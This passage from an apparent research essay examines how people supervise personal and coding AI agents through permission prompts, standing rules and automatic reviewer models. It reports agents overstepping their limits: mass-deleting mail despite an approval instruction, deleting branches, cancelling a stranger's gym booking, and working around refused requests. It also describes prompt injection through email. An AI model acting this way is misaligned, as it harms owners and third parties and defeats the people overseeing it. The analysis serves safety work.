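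But users can watch an agent closely without watching for danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The second most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), which may include some overreach. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is explicitly about safety. A developer who quickly notices that the agent is editing the wrong file could still miss a command that sends a password to a stranger.

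The two trends are also separate averages, so they don't show that the people who approved everything automatically were the ones who interrupted more. Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users also start in a mode that asks for approval, so some of the shift to automatic approval may be people finding the setting they wanted all along.

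In August, Anthropic gave a less flattering account, attributing users' approval of 97% of prompts largely to reflexive clicking. Both accounts could be true, because the people who still click through prompts may not be the ones who have turned them off. Anthropic has used both to argue against making people approve every action, so an independent study of what users do without prompts would be useful.

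Some later evidence suggests that people delegate more when they have expertise in the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with Claude rating each user's expertise in the task from the conversation. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Much of the gap in actions reflects differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, among other things, each step up the five-level expertise scale went with only 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top.

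Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only about 20% of those on how to do it, such as which commands to run. Expertise here means knowing the subject, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script for checking the accounts must follow. That accountant can judge whether the results are right, so has good reason to delegate, but may not know what else the script could do.

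Personal agents are harder to supervise by watching than coding agents are. The typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a developer can test the result before anyone else uses it. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. An OpenClaw owner can't interrupt a job that runs at 3 a.m., and Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone even though she was watching it delete her mail.

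An interruption may also come too late. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share is probably much higher for personal agents, which routinely send email.

### What software practitioners weigh

If people make a considered trade, they should give an agent more freedom when a mistake would cost little. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about this directly, first in 18 interviews and then in a survey of 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions:

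| What the agent asks for | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | more likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access with a clear boundary | more likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Permission to delete files | less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | would never grant | 58.9% |
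| Administrator rights | would never grant | 56.1% |

These answers depend closely on how much damage is likely. One interviewee asks the agent why something should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. The interviewee also keeps backups to undo mistakes. Most respondents are also more willing to grant a permission in an isolated environment, where there is less to lose.

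Most of these practitioners would never let an agent see their email, but an OpenClaw agent can't find a receipt or watch for messages from school without that access. Both choices could be reasonable. Email access adds almost nothing to a coding agent, so a developer loses nothing by refusing it, while a personal agent without it can't do much of what it is meant to do. Developers may also refuse because they understand the danger better than hobbyists do. The survey included only software practitioners, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

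Trust also makes practitioners less cautious. In the survey, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 31.8% watched the agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Less checking is sensible if the danger is ordinary mistakes and the agent rarely makes them. But a good track record is a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection, because an agent can handle a thousand harmless emails well and still obey the first malicious one.

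Deadlines have the same effect, but approving requests because of one may not be a considered choice. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result afterwards. Someone who accepts a known risk to meet a deadline is making a trade, but someone too rushed to think about the risk approves the same requests without making one. Another interviewee described just hoping that the agent would do the right thing.

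Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver. Their study also relies on what people say they would do, and the phone studies found that people overstate their caution. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

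### Who is missing from the calculation

The Reddit evidence has a similar problem. Ma and colleagues studied people who chose to post in the first months after OpenClaw became popular, when it was still awkward to install. One person may have written many of the posts. Some may be advertising, since two of the published excerpts praise a product using the same unusual phrase, "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)".

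People who were harmed may also have stopped using their agents. An owner who lost important files in February and uninstalled the program would probably not be posting about its benefits in April. But some victims post because something went wrong, so the results aren't biased in only one direction. The least visible victims are probably those who never noticed that someone had copied their passwords. Owners may also change their minds about what they handed over. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied this reaction as "delegation regret" among students using OpenClaw.

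Even a well-informed owner has little reason to consider the risk to other people. A mailbox contains messages from friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to let an agent read them, and a hijacked agent could write to all of them in the owner's name. In the gym-booking case, the owner moved up the waiting list because the agent cancelled a stranger's place. An owner who weighed only their own gains and losses might accept both the mailbox access and the cancellation.

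In Herley's phishing example, the time needed to check web addresses was worth more than the total cost of phishing, including the losses that banks covered. The example therefore holds even when costs to other people are counted. Nobody has worked out a comparable total for personal agents, so wide permissions could benefit most owners and still do more harm than good overall.

Users also can't easily make a considered choice about a permission without knowing what it covers. Most of the surveyed practitioners were wary of letting an agent delete files, yet nearly half of Claude Code users had a rule broad enough to allow it. Some of these users may have decided the convenience was worth the risk, while others may have thought they were only letting the agent run Python.

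## Fourth view: users misjudge what they have allowed

On the fourth view, many owners have looser settings than they would choose if they understood the agent better. For example, someone who thinks an allow rule only lets the agent run Python hasn't accepted the risk of deleted files, because they don't know the rule creates it.

### An instruction mistaken for a limit

The best-known example involves Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her mail in bulk after she had told it to wait for her approval. She described the incident on X in February 2026, and the post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). At that gathering, Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, but Windows Central's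 *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue had taken some care. She had used the same workflow on a small "toy" inbox for weeks and deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. When someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's limits or had made a rookie mistake, she said it was a rookie mistake and that she "got overconfident" after those weeks of success.

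Yue mistook an instruction to the model for an enforced limit. The two can look the same for a long time, because in both cases the agent proposes something and waits. The difference shows only when the model loses or fails to follow the instruction. The toy inbox was too small to trigger the condensing that erased Yue's instruction, so more weeks of the same test would have made her more confident without making her real inbox any safer.

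OpenClaw's developers name four kinds of enforced limit: restrictions on which tools the agent can use, command approvals, the sandbox, and lists of who may message the agent. A mail login that can read messages but not delete them would also have protected Yue. The developers also advise owners to keep enforced limits wherever they would not accept the damage "on a bad day".

After the deletions, the agent told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then act. A note in memory should outlast a chat message, but it is still text that the model may not follow. An owner who relied on it would again be misjudging what they have allowed the agent to do.

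The incident fits the fourth view better than the third. Yue wanted the agent to ask before deleting and believed that it would, so she had not decided that unsupervised deletion was worth the risk. One case can't show how many owners share her misunderstanding, but it shows that someone who works in AI safety can have it.

### What people can't see

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) looked for similar misunderstandings among developers. Yan used 1,161 public GitHub reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to reconstruct 30 episodes in which a coding agent did something its user had not expected.

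Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent continue without asking again. People may base it on a rule the software enforces, an instruction they wrote, or just the agent's good behaviour so far. These offer very different protection, but during a session people tend to treat them as one boundary.

In 17 of the 30 episodes, a control worked as its developers had built it, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a subfolder of a project, as the documentation allows. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files by running commands instead, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

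Other people made the same mistake as Yue. One told the agent to delete only old files and to show them before deleting anything, but it deleted thousands of current notes.

In three episodes, an enforced control failed even though the user had understood it correctly, so better understanding would not have prevented every failure. One Gemini CLI user had written 14 rules against dangerous commands and confirmed that all were active, but the agent still twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a code project).

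No one reported noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes people noticed only after the damage was done. These counts are weak evidence of how often users misjudge their agents, because Yan selected reports in which an agent appeared to cross an expected boundary or a control had failed. They are better evidence of where misjudgments come from. In over half the cases the user could not see the missing information, so a more careful person might have made the same mistake.

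OpenClaw's settings can mislead owners in this way too. Its security check looks for owners who have configured the details of a sandbox but left the sandbox off. It also looks for ineffective bans on certain commands. These bans fail because OpenClaw compares them with the exact names of built-in commands and doesn't inspect the text that a command will run. In both cases, owners would have less protection than they thought.

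Even experienced software practitioners can have an incomplete understanding of what an agent does. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, file changes and logs. They were less clear about how the agent used data and what else it did out of their view. About 70% of the people surveyed had worked in IT for more than five years.

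Novices have similar trouble. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 31 people thought aloud while using two agent systems. The researchers identified five barriers. One was that users misunderstood how the agent worked. Another was that they trusted it too soon, which the researchers connect to handing over logins and letting it act in the real world.

Some permissions are also dangerous only in combination. Krebs on Security describes what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out private data. An agent that reads and answers email gets all three from a single connection. Its owner may know that it handles the mail but not realise that a stranger's message could make it forward the rest of the inbox.

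*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, by Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), lists three barriers for such users: they may not recognise the risks, may not know what to do about them, or may lack the computer skills to do it. Only an owner who doesn't recognise the risks is misjudging them. An owner who knows the agent has too much access but can't work out how to restrict it will have the same loose settings. Zheng and colleagues draw on older research about security software built for experts. That research doesn't measure how many OpenClaw owners face each barrier.

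### Twenty students and an email

*Assistant or Actor?* is the closest thing to an experiment on what people want from OpenClaw once they have seen it act. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw before.

After each task, students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. They rated how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, how useful it was, how well they had understood what it would do, how much they wanted it to ask first, and how much they wanted to check the result. Three of the averages show the main pattern:

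| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with every other task except the schedule. The researchers had designed the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students were about as relaxed about it as about the schedule. In the submission check, the agent only identified the right file and the student could check it before submitting, whereas the email went straight to another person and nobody could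 take it back.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an action the user would not have authorised, even when the result was good. When asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without confirmation. One thought this was risky "but it did a good job". Reactions to the schedule task were milder, with eight students surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

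However, the students had asked for the email. The task was to draft and send it, and one student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it once written. The student had still assumed there would be a chance to read the draft, and thought the agent should have paused for a review. A list of permissions would not have prevented this misunderstanding, because the student already knew that the agent could send email but had no clear sign of when it would do so.

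The claim that students regretted a good result is also weaker than it sounds. The email task had the lowest success rating of the five, so disappointing emails may explain part of the drop in trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and asking about the riskiest part of a task encourages complaints. The study's version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first, so the result may not apply to agents that offer a preview.

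The students also didn't choose the agent's settings, which the researchers had configured, and they didn't have to keep using an agent that asked for the confirmations they wanted. A student who wants to approve one email in a 45-minute session might feel differently after approving fifty. The OpenClaw owners on Reddit complained most about requests to approve things they had already decided.

Even so, the students' answers suggest that most people don't want to give an agent free rein. In a screening survey of 64 students, only 6% preferred full delegation. Before the session, 15 of the 20 participants listed security and unintended actions among their concerns, but they weren't prepared for an agent that would send an email without showing it to them. Afterwards, 18 considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it again, and seven would use it for many everyday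 tasks. They wanted to keep the agent and approve its important actions, but OpenClaw doesn't require that approval by default.

### Does perceived risk change anything?

If misjudgment explains loose settings, owners who see more risk should have tighter settings. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. Of these, 53% were under 30, 42% were students and 59% had a postgraduate degree, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

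Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Statements about risk, such as "Using OpenClaw involves potential risks", averaged 3.18, while statements about planning to keep using the program averaged 3.90.

People who perceived more risk were somewhat less inclined to continue using OpenClaw. The correlation was −0.29, which, when squared, means that perceived risk was associated with only about 8% of the variation in intention. A favourable attitude to OpenClaw had a correlation of 0.72 with intention, or about 52% of the variation.

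In Du's statistical model, perceived risk affects the intention to continue through distrust. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk goes with a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in distrust, and a rise of one standard deviation in distrust goes with a fall of 0.22 standard deviations in the intention to continue. The combined effect is 0.28 × −0.22, or about −0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny. Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't establish that perceived risk causes distrust or that distrust reduces the intention to continue.

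The link may also be weak because the survey excluded the people whose decisions were most affected by risk, those who found it unacceptable and never installed OpenClaw.

Du did not ask about settings, and no other survey has, so nobody knows whether worried owners turn on the sandbox or permission prompts. Even a survey that asked might be hard to interpret, because a worried owner may restrict the agent, feel safe, and then report tight settings and few concerns. Researchers would have to measure worry before the owner changed any settings.

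### Why a risk can feel small

People can misjudge a risk even when they know it exists. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad ones less likely. Some of them may have been right, but the group as a whole can't be at less risk than its own average. This tendency is now called optimism bias.

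The bias was stronger for bad events that students thought people could control. An agent's owner may feel in control because the agent answers messages and normally obeys. Yue presumably thought she could stop hers from her phone.

Weinstein also found that students became less optimistic after reading lists other people had made of the factors affecting their own chances, but the bias did not disappear. Warning OpenClaw owners about other people's accidents might therefore help a little, but many would still think of reasons why one won't happen to them.

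People also judge the risks of something partly by how they feel about it, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks as lower, despite having no new information about them. Under time pressure, people were even more likely to see a technology as either good and safe or bad and dangerous.

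This shortcut is misleading for a personal agent, because each extra account it can access makes it both more useful and more dangerous. In Du's survey, people who saw more advantage in OpenClaw tended to see less risk in it (correlation −0.30), as the affect heuristic would predict. But skilled owners may actually get more out of the agent and run it more safely, which would produce the same correlation without any bias.

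A third line of research compares what people say about privacy with what they do. For *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked students which personal details they would be willing to give a company. Weeks later, someone presented as a market researcher asked for those details, and the students disclosed much more than they had said they would. The Virginia Tech students who hesitated to connect OpenClaw to their real accounts might likewise connect them once the agent offered to sort their mail.

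This gap fits the third view equally well, though people often take it as a sign of misjudgment. Users may forget their concerns when someone asks for the data, or they may never have cared as much as they claimed. In either case, we can't tell whether their earlier or later answer reflects what they really want.

None of these experiments involved AI agents. Showing that an OpenClaw owner is too optimistic would also require an estimate of the real danger. Nobody has one, a problem that also arises with Herley's argument about security advice. An owner who thinks a disaster is unlikely may be right. It is easier to prove that someone is wrong about what a setting permits, because that can be checked in the settings file.

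### Telling misjudgment from choice

One way to test the third view against the fourth is to show owners what their agents have been doing and see whether they tighten their settings. Those who had knowingly accepted the risk should mostly keep their settings, while those who had misjudged it should tighten them.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that people were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. This doesn't prove that they had misjudged what they had allowed, because a mistake is also new evidence about how reliable the agent is. Someone who had understood every permission could sensibly become more cautious after seeing the agent make a mistake.

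In a better experiment, researchers would first ask OpenClaw owners what their agent can do without approval, such as whether it can delete files, and compare the answers with their settings. Every owner would then get a page where they could tighten any setting with one click. Half of the owners, chosen at random, would also see, in plain language, what their agent had done in the past month and what else their settings would have let it do.

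If the informed half tightened their settings much more, especially owners who had answered wrongly, that would be strong evidence of misjudgment. If both halves tightened them about equally, the main obstacle was probably the effort of finding and changing the settings, as the first view suggests. If hardly anyone changed anything, most owners were probably content with the risk. The researchers should check again a month later, because some owners would tighten their settings on the day and loosen them after a week of permission prompts.

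Owners would need to see what the agent could have done as well as what it did. An agent that has never received a malicious email has a spotless record, and an owner who sees only that record might give it more access. Yue's weeks with the toy inbox produced this kind of record.

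## Do rules written in advance protect better than prompts?

If owners stop reading permission prompts, they could make some decisions in advance instead. An owner with time to think could set a standing rule that the agent must never delete mail, and would then not have to spot one bad deletion among thirty prompts on a busy day. A rule enforced by the software also can't get lost in a long conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction did.

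The best test of whether advance rules protect better is Yan's experiment with people outside the software industry, in which people who set their own rules blocked less overreach than people who answered a prompt for every action. Most of their rules only postponed the decision, and when the agent later asked, they approved a larger share of the overreach than the prompt group did.

### From a sentence to an enforceable rule

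Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems in which permissions can differ from one user to the next. They sorted them by what the user has to supply:

| What the user supplies | Example | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in plain language | "Ask me before you publish anything" | 6 |
| A choice from fixed options | always, once or never | 5 |
| Labels for sensitive data | mark a request as private | 3 |
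| Structured rules | block this tool for these recipients | 2 |
| Program code | a script that checks each action | 1 |
| Nothing, because a model predicts the rule | | 5 |

The numbers add up to 22 because one system accepts both plain language and fixed options. OpenClaw's command modes are fixed options, and its list of allowed commands is a simple set of structured rules.

Software can usually apply fixed options and structured rules directly, but a model has to interpret a plain-language rule. In some systems, a model checks each action against the rule, so its answers may vary and an attacker may be able to influence them. Other systems use a model once, to translate the rule into fixed rules that ordinary software enforces.

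*IronCurtain* (Provos, 2026) describes a prototype of the second kind, which Provos built in response to OpenClaw. In one example, the owner writes that the agent may use Git freely on the local machine but must ask before any other Git operation. A model turns this into three rules. Two allow commands that read or change the local copy of a project, and the third requires the owner's approval for commands that contact another server, such as `git push`.

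The system also tests the translation. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), one step invents situations that might expose gaps or contradictions, another compares the rules with the owner's intent, and a model then revises them. Once the rules are in place, a malicious email can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the rule about `git push`.

Systems can translate and enforce a user's written rules fairly well when the rules are specific. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 16 people each wrote three rules for a system called ConLeash, which translated and enforced 45 of the 48 correctly. The three failures came from two people whose rules were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos", which leaves open whether the agent may look at the photos or attach one to an email.

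Users can catch some mistakes by checking how their request was translated into a formal permission. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a user might ask to give the agent access to the July calendar, then review and edit the permission before it takes effect. But permissions can overlap, so deleting one may not end the agent's access if another still covers it.

Some rules depend on facts the software can't check. In Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files, one rule let the agent run `npm publish`, which releases code to the public, only when making a release. Claude Code can block that command or ask the user for approval every time, but its permission rules can't check whether a release is due.

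Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four offered fixed options, and ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. The option names could mislead. For example, they repeatedly saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even under a setting called "Needs approval". A draft does little harm, but users could rule out such unapproved actions only by blocking the tool altogether.

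### Rules about consequences

Rules about commands are of little use to a user who doesn't know what the commands do. Yan's design instead bases its rules on four consequences that anyone can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The user sets each to "allow", "ask" or "never", and the rule applies to every tool with that consequence.

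To make this work with real tools, Yan built a program that sits between them and the agent. A model labels each tool from its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. If several rules apply, the strictest one takes priority. If a label is uncertain, the program asks the user.

Yan tested the classifier against labels from three human annotators. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, it identified the main type of action for 90% but got every action label right for only 69%. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%.

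The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use could be lower. But Yan did not test tools with deceptive descriptions, which a malicious skill might well contain. The classifier also gives each tool a single label, so it can't distinguish a harmless command from a destructive one when the same tool runs both. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

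### Three ways to supervise the same day

These errors could not affect the experiment because Yan categorized each simulated action by hand. All 113 participants supervised the simulated day described earlier, in which seven of the 18 actions were overreach, and saw the same action descriptions.

The first group allowed or denied every action. In the second group, participants decided only on actions that a model had not already allowed. Before the study, the model had compared each action with the participant's task and either allowed it or referred it to the participant. It allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven that overreached. It could not block any, so participants still made every decision about overreach.

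The third group set one rule for each of the four consequences before the day began. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

| | Prompt for every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
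| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the prompt-only group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the group with its own rules and the automatic-review group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required work in all three groups.

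The rules saved less effort than the table suggests. Participants who set rules saw about seven fewer prompts than the prompt-only group, but their own rules removed only about two of those per person. The other five were for the actions outside the categories.

The reason is that 114 of their 140 rules were "ask":

| Consequence | Ask | Never | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 31 | 3 | 1 |
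| Sending or publishing | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleting something | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| Accessing private information | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 114 | 16 | 10 |

(In the first three rows, the split between "never" and "allow" is derived from the totals Yan reports.) Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four consequences, so they had much the same task as the prompt-only group.

### How the protection was lost

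People with "ask" rules did much worse than people who get prompts anyway, though the two groups should do about equally well if "ask" just brings the prompts back.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or 66.8%. The prompt-only group approved 40.3%.

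If the people with rules had approved prompts at the prompt-only group's rate, they would have let through about 80 of the 199. Adding the 15 automatic approvals makes 95 out of 245, so they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the prompt-only group did. The lost protection therefore came from approvals during the run, not from careless "allow" rules.

The difference appeared for every one of the seven actions:

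| Overreaching action | Approved, prompts only | Approved, automatic review | Approved, own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
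| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

This comparison is not fully randomized, because the participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Participants who strongly opposed letting the agent read private messages could choose "never" and would then see no prompt about them, so those who did see that prompt were probably more relaxed than average about such access.

But that can explain only a small part of the gap. If the two groups had the same attitudes, and everyone who chose "never" would have refused every such prompt while everyone who chose "allow" would have approved, the people with rules would have approved about 42% of the prompts they saw, still far below 67%.

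Assignment was also only partly random, because Yan first randomized people into the three groups and then recruited more people only for the group with rules. Among the original participants alone, that group blocked 25 points less overreach than the prompt-only group, so the later recruits didn't create the difference. But only 16 of the original participants had set rules, so this estimate is rough.

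Permission fatigue is an unlikely cause, since the people with rules saw fewer prompts. They also spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the prompt-only group. A few slow participants could have raised these averages, but there is no sign that people with rules clicked faster.

One possible explanation is that setting a rule makes later requests seem already vetted. A user who has chosen "ask" for spending has put a safeguard in place. When the agent then asks to buy a lounge pass, the safeguard appears to be working, so the user may feel less need to question the purchase. This is conjecture, because Yan did not ask participants why they approved anything, and the three designs differed in several ways at once.

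The participants' earlier answers are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Before the simulated day, they had said whether the agent should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. Participants later got 56 prompts for actions of a kind they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. They may have trusted their new rule, or they may have changed their minds once they saw that the purchase cost only $12.

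A fairly simple follow-up could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give a new group the same "ask" rules, already filled in, and show them the same prompts. If that group approved only about 40% of the overreach, choosing the rules would seem to have made people less careful. If it approved about two thirds, something else in the design would be the cause.

Participants could not easily have noticed the problem. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable differences between the designs. An owner who adopts a rule like the Reddit user's "nothing sends without a human" may also feel well protected while approving messages that were not part of the task.

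### A simulation without an attacker

Yan's participants played a role for about 11 minutes with nothing of their own at stake, so they might be stricter with real bank accounts or less careful after months of prompts. Yan is the study's only author, and no one else is known to have repeated it. Yan registered the main analysis in advance, but the comparison of approval rates was exploratory.

Most of the overreach was mild, too. Yan counts approving the call to the airport as a failure to block overreach, which is correct by the study's definition but doesn't mean the user made a mistake. The share of overreach that got past people's own rules, 60%, therefore overstates the harm they would have suffered.

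The experiment involved no attacker. In a real prompt injection, an attacker could make a harmful request look like part of the job, and "ask" rules might then protect even less. A "never" rule would block the action however convincing the request was, as long as the software recognised what the action did. The experiment may therefore understate the value of decisive rules.

### Why people avoid "never"

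The clearest drawback of "never" rules is that they also block actions people want. The "sending or publishing" category included the unwanted public post, but also a reply to a dinner invitation, a message to a roommate and a meeting invite for a colleague. The two people who chose "never" for this category lost all three useful messages. Across spending, sending and deleting, "never" rules blocked 11 overreaching actions and 11 required ones.

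Private information was different because the day's tasks did not require the agent to read any. The ten people who chose "never" blocked all 20 attempts without interfering with the tasks. The 23 who chose "ask" refused only 14 of 46. If all 35 people had chosen "never" for this category and changed nothing else, the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%.

But they could not have known that when they set the rule. A real agent might need to look through private messages for a friend's address, and "ask" seems to allow for that without granting access in advance. Yan suggests that interfaces should show how often an "ask" rule would leave the decision to the user.

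Even people with firm views often chose "ask" as their rule. Before participants set their rules, Yan asked them two questions about each consequence. In 22 cases, a participant answered "never" to both questions or "do it automatically" to both. Only half of these cases led to the matching rule, and ten led to "ask".

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a larger study, found a similar reluctance to set lasting rules. Its 205 participants decided which personal data an imagined assistant could share with other services. They chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, and answered the remaining 55.5% for that occasion only.

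The share of "never" responses rose to 41.4% when participants correctly judged that the assistant did not need the data. People seem more willing to rule something out when they can see a specific request and know it is unnecessary. The researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might collect too much, so people may choose "never" less often in everyday life.

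Some developers also prefer to decide case by case. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of practitioners said they want the agent to ask each time and refuse to give it blanket permission. Only 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files, though far more were wary of it.

A ban can also be inconvenient. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that a deny rule can't have exceptions, so a developer who blocks `curl` can't exempt one trusted website within that rule. The agent may also find another way to do what the developer wanted to prevent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals.

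Narrower rules may be easier to commit to. In the ConLeash study, participants could give standing approval for certain files and recipients instead of for the whole email tool. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with these narrower options, compared with 13.3% when approval covered everything the tool could do. The study had only 16 participants and was run by the people who built the system. It also measured willingness to allow things in advance, so it is unclear whether people would choose "never" more often if the rule covered less than all spending or all messages.

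## Should a model review actions in the user's place?

Most of the rules that Yan's participants wrote only postponed their decision, and they then approved most of the actions that overreached. Another approach is to have a second model review the agent's actions, allowing ordinary ones, blocking dangerous ones and asking the user only about difficult cases.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, automatic review stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and it worked as well late in a session as early on. It also works while the user is asleep, so an overnight job doesn't have to wait for approval or run unchecked. It gives some protection to people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

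The main argument against model review is that users often have information the reviewer lacks, such as whose files are in a shared folder. Users also depend on rules that a company wrote, and one mistake in those rules can affect every user.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode runs each tool call through a fixed series of checks. It applies the user's own standing rules first, so later checks can't allow an action the user has banned. But auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as those for all Python commands, until the user switches to another mode.

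Next, Claude Code lets through actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands that change something and most requests to other computers. Anthropic's documentation lists dozens of actions that the reviewer blocks by default. Many are destructive or hard to reverse, such as mass deletion of files in cloud storage, and others would send private data to a place the user hasn't marked as trusted.

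The reviewer works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, this stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions, which cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%.

Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and its tool results. Removing the explanations keeps them from swaying the reviewer toward a bad decision, and removing the results keeps malicious text on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly.

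Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tries to delete branches on a shared server. The reviewer should block this, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their laptop. The agent then receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule it broke, and can try something safer or ask the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user is prompted to approve actions manually. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

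Users can also state a limit in the chat, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will treat it as a reason to block an action. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule, so it can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

### From preview to default

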